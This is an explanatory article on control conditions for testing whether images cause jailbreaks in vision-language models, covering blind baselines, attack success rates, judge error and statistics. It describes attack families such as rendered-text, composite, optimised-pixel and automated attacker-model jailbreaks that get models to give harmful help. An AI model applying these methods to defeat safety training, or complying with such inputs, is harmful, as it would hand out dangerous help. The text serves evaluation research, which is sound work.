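# Does the Image Cause the Jailbreak? Control Conditions in Tests of Vision-Language Models

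## Vision-language models, jailbreaks and the idea of a blind baseline

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. Chatbots that describe photographs or read figures from scanned invoices run on VLMs. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the harmful help anyway. Since about 2023, researchers have published many jailbreaks that include a picture, often claiming that the picture is what defeats the safety training.

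That claim is hard to check because a visual jailbreak nearly always comes with text, and the text may be what causes the jailbreak. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV-28K*, tested ten open models of that period and found that jailbreak texts succeeded whether the accompanying image was blank, random noise or an ordinary photograph. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, reported nearly the opposite for four published attacks. A plain harmful request rarely succeeded on most of their models, with or without a harmless unrelated picture, while the attack images raised the success rate substantially. The two results are compatible, since Luo's group started from texts already built to jailbreak and Chen's comparison started from plain requests. Both depend on a blind baseline, a control in which the model gets no image, or an image with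 no information relevant to the request.

### How an image reaches the language model

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector (a long list of numbers) before processing it. A VLM must also turn images into vectors. Its vision encoder, a separately trained network such as CLIP or SigLIP, typically divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. A connecting module then converts those vectors into a form the language model can use.

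*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) lists the common designs for that module. The simplest is a projection layer, which maps each patch vector into the same space as the word vectors. The resulting "visual tokens" join the text tokens in the input sequence. A Q-Former first condenses the patch vectors into a smaller, fixed number. With cross-attention, the visual vectors stay outside the text sequence, and layers inside the language model use them while it processes the words. In every design, the language model produces the answer. The book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes the task of answering a question about a picture as p(a | I, q), the probability of answer a given image I and question q. Without the image, this becomes p(a | q).

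Much of a VLM's refusal behaviour comes from its underlying language model, which typically learned it from text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) attributes the resulting weakness to "mismatched generalization", a term it takes from Wei and colleagues. The term means that safety training fails to extend to everything the model has become able to do, including processing new kinds of input. A VLM may be able to read a request in a photograph but have been trained on very few examples of refusing such requests.

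There is also some evidence from inside the models. Image vectors and text vectors tend to lie apart, and the distance between them is called the modality gap. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a larger gap were more likely to respond unsafely to harmful prompts. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searched for single units in the network that matter for refusal. It found 48 to 130 per model for harmful text but only zero to nine for harmful images, and those few seemed tied to surface features of the test pictures. These findings make visual jailbreaks plausible, but they don't show whether a particular attack exploits the gap.

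### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the answer as real harmful help. The judge is nearly always another language model, because the volume is too large for people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, collected 261,120 answers from 16 VLMs. They had GPT-5 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or a 5 as a success, so that

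ASR = (answers scored 4 or 5) / (all answers).

Refusals, warnings and high-level discussion did not count as successful attacks. On identical test cases, the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution about its own figure.

Other groups count successes differently. Chen and colleagues used the StrongREJECT rubric, in which a judge model gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers on how specific and how convincing they are. The average of the two ratings is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success. Changing the judge moved their results by roughly 0.10, so they put little weight on the exact size of differences in that range. Azulay and colleagues took a majority vote of three judge models, but gave every attack five attempts per request and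 recorded a success if any one of them worked, which gives a higher figure than a single attempt would. An ASR is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other ASRs from the same study, and a control that gets fewer attempts than the attack is not valid.

With image inputs, a model may fail to give harmful help simply because it could not make out the picture. Wang and colleagues therefore also computed a conditional ASR, which leaves out the cases where the model misread the input. A low ordinary ASR with a fairly high conditional ASR points more to trouble reading the input than to good safety training.

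### Where the harm sits

Chen and colleagues describe an attack as a recipe that turns a harmful query q into an image I and an accompanying text t, the wrapper. The model receives only I and t, but the judge compares the answer with q, so a study can record harm even when neither the image nor the text states the request openly. The payload is the part of the input that carries the request, and the bare query is the same request in plain words, without the attack's wording or image.

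Harmful intent can sit in the text, in the image, or in the relation between them. In the first case, the text contains the harmful request and the picture only accompanies it. In the second, the words are innocuous and the picture contains the request. In the third, more awkward case, the text is harmless by itself but may be harmful when paired with the image. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collects such pairs, including a neutral question about getting results with some equipment, shown next to a picture of drugs and syringes.

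Published visual attacks fall into a few broad families. Pixel-optimised images are made by an algorithm that adjusts pixels step by step until the model becomes more likely to comply. A person may see the change as faint noise or not see it at all. These attacks usually require access to the model's internals, so Chen and colleagues excluded them from their controlled comparison, which allowed an attacker only to send inputs and receive answers. A second family, of which FigStep is the best-known example, renders text as a picture, so the model receives the same payload as an image instead of as text. Azulay and colleagues cite evaluations from 2024 in which attacks of this type were already becoming less effective against the leading models.

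Topic-related pictures show the subject of the request, as in the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, or make the request look legitimate. Wang and colleagues included identity credentials and authorisation documents among their picture types. Composites put several sub-images into one frame. The paper on the composite attack CS-DJ attributes the attack's success to visual complexity, which it says distracts the model's safety processing. The paper on VisCo, an attack built on an invented visual scenario, credits context instead. Chen and colleagues object that each of these attacks changes several properties of the image at once, so comparing their success rates cannot settle which explanation is right. The families also overlap. Some of the attacks in Azulay and colleagues' paper leave the request unstated and rely on the model to infer it from the scene.

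### Blind baselines in other fields

Researchers on visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question about it, ran into the same difficulty a decade ago. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that a system could answer many questions in the leading dataset correctly without the picture. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" every time, without reading the rest of the question, was right 87% of the time. The people who wrote the questions could see the picture, so they usually asked about things that were in it.

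A model trained on the questions alone reached 48.21% accuracy, about four fifths of the 60.36% scored by the winner of the 2016 challenge, which had the images. Goyal and colleagues concluded that models had been exploiting patterns in language and that the field had overestimated what they could do. They then paired each question, where they could, with a second, similar picture for which the right answer was different. Models trained on the old data did worse on the new set, with the challenge winner falling to 54.22% and the language-only model to 41.40%. One model gave the same answer for both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs.

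Two years later the pattern turned up in text. In natural language inference, a model gets a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis only. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On the two MultiNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label. The classifier could do this because crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and their wording often indicated the label. Workers asked for a contradiction, for example, tended to use "nobody" or "never". When Gururangan and colleagues kept only the SNLI items that the blind classifier had got wrong, the accuracy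 of the best model given both premise and hypothesis dropped from 86.5% to 72.7%. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress.

The third case comes from privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. For *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) took eight published test sets and built "blind" classifiers, which did not use the model under attack. These beat the best reported attack on every set. WikiMIA takes its "members" from Wikipedia event pages older than 2017 and its "non-members" from pages after the start of 2023. On this set, a classifier that only counts words identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best reported attack. Checking only the dates mentioned in each text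 identified 52.3%. Some of the other margins were tiny (79.9 against 79.6 on one set), but even a tie would have undermined the evaluation. Das and colleagues concluded that the existing evaluations gave no information about leakage from the models, and urged researchers to test on models whose training and held-out data came from a random split.

Language inference researchers disagreed about how much a good blind score proves about the full model. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote the context in 600 examples so that the right label changed, and left the rest of each item the same. A model trained on full inputs followed the change in at least 75% of cases for most kinds of edit, but in only 42% for one kind. They took this to mean that a strong blind baseline shows only that a model could be ignoring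 the rest of the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and found that whether a model does so depends on the task and the data.

A poor score from a blind baseline can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added an artificial shortcut to a dataset by splitting each label into two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word alone gave away the label, so the premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines could only guess, while a model that saw both words could work out every label. Jailbreaks have the same structure when their harm lies in the relation between picture and text.

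Blind baselines are now a common check on VLM benchmarks, and the scores are still sometimes high. GPT-4o (2024) answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in the benchmark MMMU correctly without the images, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). On the Vietnamese exam benchmark *VMMU* (2025), commercial VLMs averaged 51.47% without the visual evidence, about twice chance, and Gemini-3-Pro reached 64.01%. On other benchmarks, scores drop sharply without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), the tested models scored between 34 and 61 points lower on the benchmark's basic questions when the image was removed. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models with both the image and the question, with either one alone, and with neither, which leaves only the answer options.

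Hu and colleagues brought a variant of the idea to multimodal safety, in which the judge does not see the image. They asked a safety classifier whether each image-text pair in four datasets was harmful, then asked again with the text alone. In the VLSafe dataset, it flagged 91.35% of the pairs, and it still flagged 91.08% when given only the text. The difference was below one percentage point on all four datasets, because the text already revealed what the picture showed. This also explained why safety training on text alone had worked about as well on such datasets as training on images and text together. When Hu and colleagues wrote neutral questions that did not reveal the picture's content, text-only training did worse than training on both.

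For the older baselines, Gururangan and Das trained a separate blind classifier, whereas a jailbreak study usually reruns the same VLM with part of the input altered. The presence effect is the change in ASR from adding any image at all, even an empty one. The content effect is the further change that comes from what the image shows, measured against a placebo image, which is a blank, noise or unrelated picture. Each control below also holds the model, the judge and the number of attempts fixed.

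| Control condition | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Bare query | The attack's image and wrapper both go; the request appears in plain words | The harmful request |
| Text-only control | The image goes | The attack's text: the wrapper, with the payload if the text carried it |
| Placebo image: blank | An empty picture replaces the attack image | All the text, and the presence of an image |
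| Placebo image: noise | Random pixels replace the attack image | All the text, and the presence of an image |
| Placebo image: unrelated | A picture with no bearing on the request replaces the attack image | All the text, and the presence of an image |
| Unperturbed image | The optimiser's changes to the pixels go | The original picture and all the text |
| Reassigned image | Each request gets an image made for a different request | All the text, and the set of images as a whole |
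| Text-equivalent control | The image's content moves into the text | The request and, as far as possible, the information and the wrapper |

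## What each control condition can and cannot attribute to the image

With everything else in a study held fixed, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the text t and the image v. ASR(t, v) is the rate with both, and ASR(t, none) is the rate for the text-only control. A claim about what an image adds is a claim about the difference between two such rates. Except in the case of the carrier effect, that difference describes the image's contribution only if t is the same in both rates.

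In the table below, w is the attack's wrapper and c is the content that the attack puts into its picture.

| Effect | Subtraction | What a large value supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence effect | ASR(t, placebo) − ASR(t, none) | Adding a picture, even an empty one, weakens refusal | Whether the picture's content matters |
| Content effect | ASR(t, attack image) − ASR(t, placebo) | Something about this particular picture matters | Which property matters, and whether words would do as well |
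| Perturbation effect | ASR(t, adversarial image) − ASR(t, unperturbed image) | The optimiser's pixel changes matter | Whether random changes of the same size would do as much |
| Carrier effect | ASR(w, picture of c) − ASR(w plus c in words, placebo) | Sending c as a picture works better than sending it as text | Why the model handles the two forms differently |

The presence and content effects add up to the whole difference between the attack and its text-only control. Suppose an attack text succeeds 20% of the time alone, 24% with a blank image, 27% with an ordinary photograph, and 52% with the same photograph after an optimiser has altered its pixels. The presence effect (blank image versus text alone) is 4 points. The content effect (altered photograph versus blank image) is 28 points, 25 of which come from the pixel changes. With only the 20% and 52% rates, we would know that the image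 added 32 points, but not that the pixel changes added most of them. The split also depends on which placebo image is used, because a blank square, random noise and a holiday snapshot may give different rates, so a study has to specify its placebo.

The carrier effect is the exception because measuring it requires moving information from one input to the other, which changes the text. The text arm in the table includes a placebo image because removing the image would mix the presence effect into the result. The carrier effect can be negative if a model misreads the picture, since the same request in words may then succeed more often.

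In such comparisons, Chen and colleagues credited a difference to one property of the image only if no other property they had measured changed between the two conditions. Otherwise they called the difference "jointly attributed" and did not divide it among the properties. The rule is limited because it covers only measured properties. On Gemma 3 4B, two renderings of the same composite attack had attack success rates of 60% and 41%, and the gap coincided with a difference in the white padding around the sub-images, which they had not set out to study. They also acknowledge that they set the rule after collecting the data.

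### Contribution, necessity and sufficiency

"The image causes the jailbreak" can mean at least three things. An image contributes if adding it raises the attack success rate while the text stays the same. It is necessary for a given text if the attack fails without it. It is sufficient if the attack succeeds when the image is paired with text that fails by itself, such as the bare query, so sufficiency depends on which text counts as neutral.

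An image that raises a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 66% contributes to the jailbreak, but it isn't necessary for most requests. If an image and a wrapper each fail alone but succeed together, each is necessary but not sufficient. The split code words that Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built into their dataset had this structure.

A text-only control misses the image's effect when the wrapper alone and the image alone would each get past the refusal training. Removing the image then changes nothing, so the control gives an image effect of zero. This result doesn't show that the image is harmless, because the control doesn't test the image with a plain request.

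An attack may depend on the picture itself or only on the information in it. A text-only control removes both, so telling these cases apart requires a text-equivalent control, which removes the picture but gives its information in words.

### When the wording changes along with the image

The commonest way to overstate the image's role is to compare the full attack with the bare query. Consider a hypothetical model with these success rates:

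| | No image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5% | 8% |
| Reworded request | 60% | 66% |

The bare query succeeds 5% of the time, and the full attack, which rewords the query and adds an image, succeeds 66% of the time. Rewording alone adds 55 points. Adding the image raises the success rate by 6 points for the reworded request and by 3 for the plain one. A paper that reports only the bare query and the full attack may well credit the image with the whole 61-point gap. If a blank image brought the reworded request to 65%, only 1 of the image's 6 points would come from its content.

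Published comparisons often have this gap. For example, Chen and colleagues compared plain requests with attack images, but only the attack images came with wrappers.

In this example, the image adds little whichever way its contribution is calculated, but with other results the choice of calculation can matter. Suppose the reworded request without an image succeeded only 7% of the time, while the other three rates stayed at 5%, 8% and 66%. The full attack would still be 61 points above the bare query, but the image would add 3 points to the plain request and 59 to the reworded one. Most of the gain would come from combining the image with the rewording, so neither figure could be treated as the image's share. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it is 56 points (59 minus 3). The bare query and the full attack have the same success rates in both examples, so only the other two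 conditions can distinguish them.

Small interactions deserve less trust, partly because they depend on the scale. In the first table, the image seems to help the reworded request more, adding 6 points compared with 3 for the plain request. In terms of odds (successes divided by failures), it helps the plain request more, multiplying the odds by about 1.65, compared with 1.29 for the reworded one. Anyone claiming that a picture "amplifies" a text jailbreak should show that the claim holds on both scales, or at least specify which one they used.

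### When the request is inside the picture

The opposite error is to understate what the text does. Suppose an attack renders the harmful request as a picture, and the accompanying text only refers to it. The attack succeeds 50% of the time, while the same text without the image succeeds 1% of the time. Deleting the image also deletes the request, and with no request for the model to act on, the attack will fail almost every time. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that vision weakens refusal.

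A text-equivalent control is more informative. If the wrapper succeeds 48% of the time with the request typed out, the wrapper accounts for nearly all of the attack's success and the image adds little. If it succeeds only 6% of the time, the model usually refuses the request as text but often accepts it as an image. That is a carrier effect of 44 points, assuming both text versions come with a placebo image. The text-only rate would be 1% in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

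Placebo images don't solve the problem, since a blank picture also removes the request. A reassigned image may be worse, because the model could comply fully with the harmful request in the picture it received and the judge could still record a failure after checking for a different request. The bare query restores the request but removes the wrapper.

The same confound can arise between two attack images. Chen and colleagues built composites of one, four and twelve sub-images to test whether visual complexity makes attacks more effective. The ASR on Gemma 3 4B rose from 16% to 62%, but they then found that the sub-images containing the harmful text appeared only in the twelve-part version. They built a new series in which that text was always visible and only the number of distinct filler images changed, and the ASR stayed at about 46%. The new series tests the variety of the filler rather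 than the number of sub-images, so it does not settle the original question, but it does remove the evidence that the first series seemed to provide.

### Comparing conditions request by request

Even with the right control, two rates can differ by luck. Most studies send the same requests under both conditions, which allows a paired comparison. Here are hypothetical results for 200 requests:

| | Succeeds without image | Fails without image |
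|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with image | 95 | 25 |
| Fails with image | 15 | 65 |

The ASR is 60% with the image (120 of 200) and 55% without it (110 of 200). McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 40 requests whose outcome changed. If the image made no overall difference, each of those 40 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, so the expected split is 20 to 20. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

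(25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +11 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to about −5 to +15.

The two ASRs alone are not enough to run this test. If the image had turned ten failures into successes and no successes into failures, the rates would again be 60% and 55%, but the statistic would be 10 and p about 0.002. This is a good reason for studies to publish results for each request.

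Studies with many models and controls also need to correct for the number of tests. With 13 independent tests and no real effects, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Chen and colleagues corrected for their 13 main tests, and five remained significant. Only one of the five met their rule for attributing the effect to a single property of the image.

### Running the same condition twice

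In the table above, 15 requests succeeded only without the image. These may be due to chance rather than to the image making the model more cautious. A VLM's word choice is usually partly random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, two identical attempts will have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is half the time at p = 0.5.

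Running one condition against itself measures how often outcomes change when the inputs don't. Chen and colleagues ran Gemma 3 4B three times on identical inputs and estimated that two runs would disagree on about 10% to 12% of requests. At that rate, 20 to 24 of the 200 hypothetical requests would change outcome with nothing altered, compared with the 40 that changed when the image was removed. McNemar's test already allows for such flips when it assesses the net difference, but the repeat run shows how far to trust claims about individual requests, such as "these 25 needed the image".

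Repeat runs also make estimates steadier. In one of Chen's comparisons, shrinking the harmful text to a quarter of the canvas seemed to raise the ASR by 7 points in a single run (p = 0.003), but the difference was 1.2 points with three runs per condition. A permutation test of the second figure shuffled each request's six results between the two conditions thousands of times, and the shuffled difference was at least as large as the real one 36% of the time.

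Repeat runs cannot reveal the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. The total variance is the sum of the two. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Repeat runs would show no variation, yet a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Data noise matters to a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about harmful requests in general, but not to one who cares only about a fixed list.

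Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging over several runs reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang calculated that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one run each to be significant. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The balance between the two kinds of noise may be different in jailbreak tests, but many of these tests use a few hundred requests or fewer, and the image effects they measure are often below 11 points.

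### Equal attempts and equal judging

Where one success in several attempts is enough, as in Azulay and colleagues' scoring, the number of attempts can matter a great deal. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Much smaller differences in the number of attempts also matter. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, an attack with an image that gets five attempts will have an attack success rate of 67%, while its text-only control with one attempt will have a rate of 20%, even though the image does nothing.

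*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an imbalance like this in a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues. One text attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had only one. Chouldechova's group also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B (2023), 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% reported for the best of 17 published jailbreaks, although different judges produced the two figures. The bare query is therefore a much stronger control when it gets as many attempts as the attack.

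Giving each condition the same number of attempts doesn't remove every difference between them. Suppose every request in one condition has a 20% chance of success per attempt, while in another a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both have a single-attempt ASR of 20%, but with ten attempts the first rises to 89% and the second stays at 20%. Reporting the single-attempt rate next to the best-of-K rate shows this difference. Search effort also needs to be matched, because a control text that nobody has tried to improve is a weak comparison for an image chosen as the best of hundreds. Nguyen and colleagues add that attacks with equal response counts can still use unequal computation, for example when one uses extra models or gradient calculations.

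The judge can also create a difference. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Their example has two sets of answers, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each set.

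An image could easily mislead the judge, since it changes what the model writes about. An answer that only describes the picture contains no refusal, so a crude judge may count it as harmful help. Something similar happened with text in Nguyen's experiments, where attacks translated into less common languages scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when it assessed the content. Many of one model's answers were just translations of the request. The remedy is to have people check a sample of answers from each condition separately. Chen and colleagues did this for 250 answers and estimated that human labels would move the ASR by between −3 and +7 points, depending on the condition. These corrections didn't change the order of the conditions, but they are as large as many of the differences that control experiments try to detect.

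### Floors and ceilings

An image can barely raise an attack success rate (ASR) that is already near 100%, and removing or replacing the image can't lower an ASR of zero. If a jailbreak text alone succeeds 97% of the time, adding an image can raise the ASR by at most 3 points, even if the same image might have a large effect with weaker text. A model that refuses every request will have an ASR of zero with the attack image, a placebo image or no image.

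Chen and colleagues encountered both limits. GPT-4o had an ASR of 0% on all four versions of their rendered-text attack. The judge's underlying scores for the basic version were also close to zero, at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's ASR stayed between 84% and 86% whatever the filler images showed. Neither result is good evidence that the images make no difference.

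A jailbreak success rate of 0% may not reflect the model's behavior. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sent composites filled with noise, all 313 requests returned either an empty response or an error from the provider's interface, and the test software recorded each one as a refusal. The resulting 0% therefore doesn't show how the model responds to noise.

The usual remedy is to choose wrappers and requests that give middling success rates, so that the ASR can rise or fall. For an additional model, Chen and colleagues checked that every rate in one of their experiments fell between 10% and 90%. However, results obtained this way apply to attacks of middling strength and may not extend to a model that almost always refuses.

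### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

In the 200-request example, p was about 0.11, and the confidence interval included both zero and a gain of 11 points. The test was too small to support a claim that the attack "works equally well without the image". If the true difference is 5 points and a fifth of the requests change outcome, a study needs about 625 requests for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 313 requests, Chen and colleagues could reliably detect differences of roughly 6 to 10 points in their comparisons of filler images. They estimate that a replication would need 830 requests to detect a difference of 6 points.

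To claim that the image makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test, which presumes an important difference unless the data rule it out. They first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter to them, preferably before seeing the data. They then test whether they can rule out both an increase and a decrease of at least that size. At the usual 5% level, they can do so if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the hypothetical study does not show equivalence, because its 90% interval runs from about 0 to 10.

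Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. If the image has no effect but a fifth of the requests still change outcome by chance, a study needs about 700 requests for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 percentage points, and about 1,900 for equivalence within 3. Averaging over repeat runs would reduce these numbers. A large enough study can also find a difference that is statistically significant but practically equivalent to zero, such as a gain of 2 points with an interval from 1 to 3.

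Chen and colleagues ran one equivalence test on the effect of adding plain padding around the harmful text, using a margin of 5 points. On GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, ASR was 7.4 points higher with padding (95% interval 2.2 to 12.5). The test was inconclusive because the interval included values above and below the margin. They also chose the margin after the fact, based on the differences their study could detect. The interval doesn't rule out a fairly large effect, although they describe the effect as small.

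## Removing the image

The simplest check on a visual jailbreak is to send it again without the picture. Papers may label the result "text-only", a term that covers two different tests. Chen and colleagues use it to mean the bare query, which removes the attack's wording as well as its image. *IDEATOR* (2024), which describes a system that writes visual jailbreaks automatically, uses it to mean the text part of the attack without the image part. The same attack can score very differently on the two tests.

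### The bare query and the wrapper alone

The bare query measures how often a model would have helped without any attack, and some older models helped often. According to *IDEATOR*, MiniGPT-4 (2023) gave harmful help on 53.3% of plain requests for disinformation and 57.3% of those about violence or crime. In the paper's rerun of the MM-SafetyBench attack on the same requests, the rates were 57.8% and 62.7%. These gaps of about five points mean very little, because the test set had only 40 instructions across four categories.

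Deleting only the image tests whether the attack's text works without it. If the text wrapper around the query succeeds about as often without the image, the text accounts for the jailbreak, even when the bare query almost never works.

The two controls are the same when an attack sends the harmful request in plain words and relies entirely on the picture. VAJM does this with a single image optimised to work with many requests. In *IDEATOR*'s tests on MiniGPT-4, VAJM succeeded on 68.0% of 100 requests, compared with 35.0% for the plain requests alone. The wording was the same, so the image accounts for the 33-point difference, although any picture might have produced part of it.

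### When the text points to a missing picture

Deleting an image can leave a dangling reference in the text. In the pair from Hu and colleagues that shows drugs and syringes, the question mentions "this equipment", which refers to nothing once the image is gone. The model may ask which equipment the user means, or assume it is a treadmill and give fitness advice. In both cases the judge records a failed attack, so the attack success rate (ASR) drops for a reason unrelated to safety training.

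Removing the image can make an attack fail even when the text contains the whole request. Suppose an attack states its request in words but sets it in a story about a person in an attached photograph. Without the photograph, the model still has everything it needs to answer, but it may instead reply that no photograph was attached.

Dangling references mostly make the image look more necessary than it is. If a wrapper keeps working without its image, that is therefore good evidence that the image matters little, but if it stops working, that is much weaker evidence that the image was defeating the model's safety training.

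Researchers can edit the mention of the picture out of the text, but because this changes the wording, they must also rerun the full attack with the edited text. They can also substitute a placebo image, so that the text still has a picture to refer to. An easier step is to check whether the failed attempts were refusals. The StrongREJECT judge marks refusals separately, so a study that uses it can report the refusal rate next to the ASR. Suppose removing an image cuts an attack's ASR from 60% to 10% while the refusal rate stays at 20%. Most of the lost successes must have turned into something other than refusals, so the drop is more likely to come from a prompt that is unclear without its picture than from restored safety behavior.

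Chen and colleagues accidentally ran something close to this test. In their flawed first series of composites, only the twelve-part version contained the harmful text. GPT-4o's ASR was 0.3% with one sub-image, 4.8% with four and 30.7% with twelve. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the figures were 11.8%, 21.1% and 82.1%. The low rates are poor evidence of good safety training, because the models had almost never received a readable request to refuse.

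Gemma 3 4B's results on the same series are harder to explain. With a single sub-image and no readable request, its success rate was 16%, more than twice its rate on plain harmful requests. The sub-images were computer-generated scenes, and some may have revealed the topic. In a second series, which used a fixed-size canvas, the rate for the one-part version was only 2.9%. So even when the payload is missing, the success rate can depend on what remains in the image.

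### What the attack package adds to a plain request

Chen and colleagues also deliberately tested what the image contributes. They sent five models each of the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT set, which covers six categories of harm, first on its own and then with an ordinary, unrelated photograph containing no text. The table compares these two controls with the published attacks, which got one attempt per request.

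| ASR (%) | Bare query | Bare query + unrelated photo | FigStep (rendered text) | CS-DJ (composite) | VisCo (invented scenario) | MML (disguised text, two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 28 | 26 | 81 and 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1 | 32 | 3 | 2 and 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13 | 29 | 24 | 90 and 41 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7 | 4.8 | 29 | 60 | 57 | 96 and 95 |
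| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6 | 10.9 | 73 | 84 | 67 | 78 and 39 |

On GPT-4o, 4 of the 313 plain requests succeeded. None succeeded with the unrelated photograph, and 89 (28.4%) succeeded with the composite attack. The models therefore comply with plain requests too rarely to explain the attack results, whereas on MiniGPT-4 such compliance could explain part of them. But in five of the 25 combinations of model and attack, the ASR was 3% or less, so the attack added little or nothing. Four of those five involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. The provider had intercepted some of that model's inputs in other experiments, but the check that revealed this did not cover these runs, so interception could explain these low rates.

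The photograph made little difference to plain requests on any model. GPT-4o's drop from four successes to none could be chance (p = 0.125 on an exact McNemar's test), though it looks like added caution. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking rose from 27 successes to 34, which Chen and colleagues flag as an exception. If 13 or more requests changed outcome, counting both directions, a net gain of seven would miss the usual 5% threshold, and sampling alone could quite possibly cause that many changes. The choice of judge also matters more when rates are this low. The main judge gave GPT-4o a success rate of 0% on the rendered-text attack and all its variants, while a second judge from outside OpenAI gave rates between 4.8% and 9.6%.

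The rise from 1.3% to 28.4% is much too large for these doubts to matter, but it is hard to say what caused it. Only the attack images came with wrappers, while the unrelated photographs came with the plain harmful request. Switching from the control to the composite attack therefore replaced the request in the text with a harmless-looking wrapper, broke the request into smaller questions, and put those in a picture surrounded by filler images. The paper describes the 28.4% as a result on "the identical prompts", which is true of the underlying requests but not of the text the model received.

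Any of these changes could have produced the gain. Even without an image, models often refuse a blunt request but answer the same request when it is worded more mildly. The paper reports no result for the wrapper without an image, so readers can't tell whether the wrapper and the smaller questions, typed as ordinary text, would account for nearly all of the gain or almost none of it. The paper also doesn't print the wrappers, and access to the archive of input texts is restricted, so outside readers can't easily judge how much effect the wrappers might have alone.

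The photograph control shows that adding an irrelevant picture to a plain request changes little, but it doesn't close this gap, because a picture might matter more beside a wrapper that already weakens the model's tendency to refuse. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments, which keep the instruction fixed and vary only the image. Their image-contribution control supports only the conclusion that the whole attack works on most of these models and that a plain request with an irrelevant picture doesn't. Their stronger claim, that image content contributes to the attack's success, may well be right, but this comparison can't establish it.

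### Splitting one attack into text and image

*IDEATOR* comes closer to the missing comparison by splitting its attack into parts. The attack uses one VLM against another. The attacking model writes a text and a description of a picture, an image generator draws the picture, and the attacking model revises both after it sees the reply. It can follow up to seven separate lines of attack for three rounds each, or 21 attempts per request. The target was MiniGPT-4, the requests were 100 harmful goals from the AdvBench list, and people rather than a model reviewed the answers.

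| Attack on MiniGPT-4 | ASR | Average queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 86.0% | 7.46 |
| Image only | 85.0% | 5.84 |
| Text and image together | 94.0% | 5.34 |

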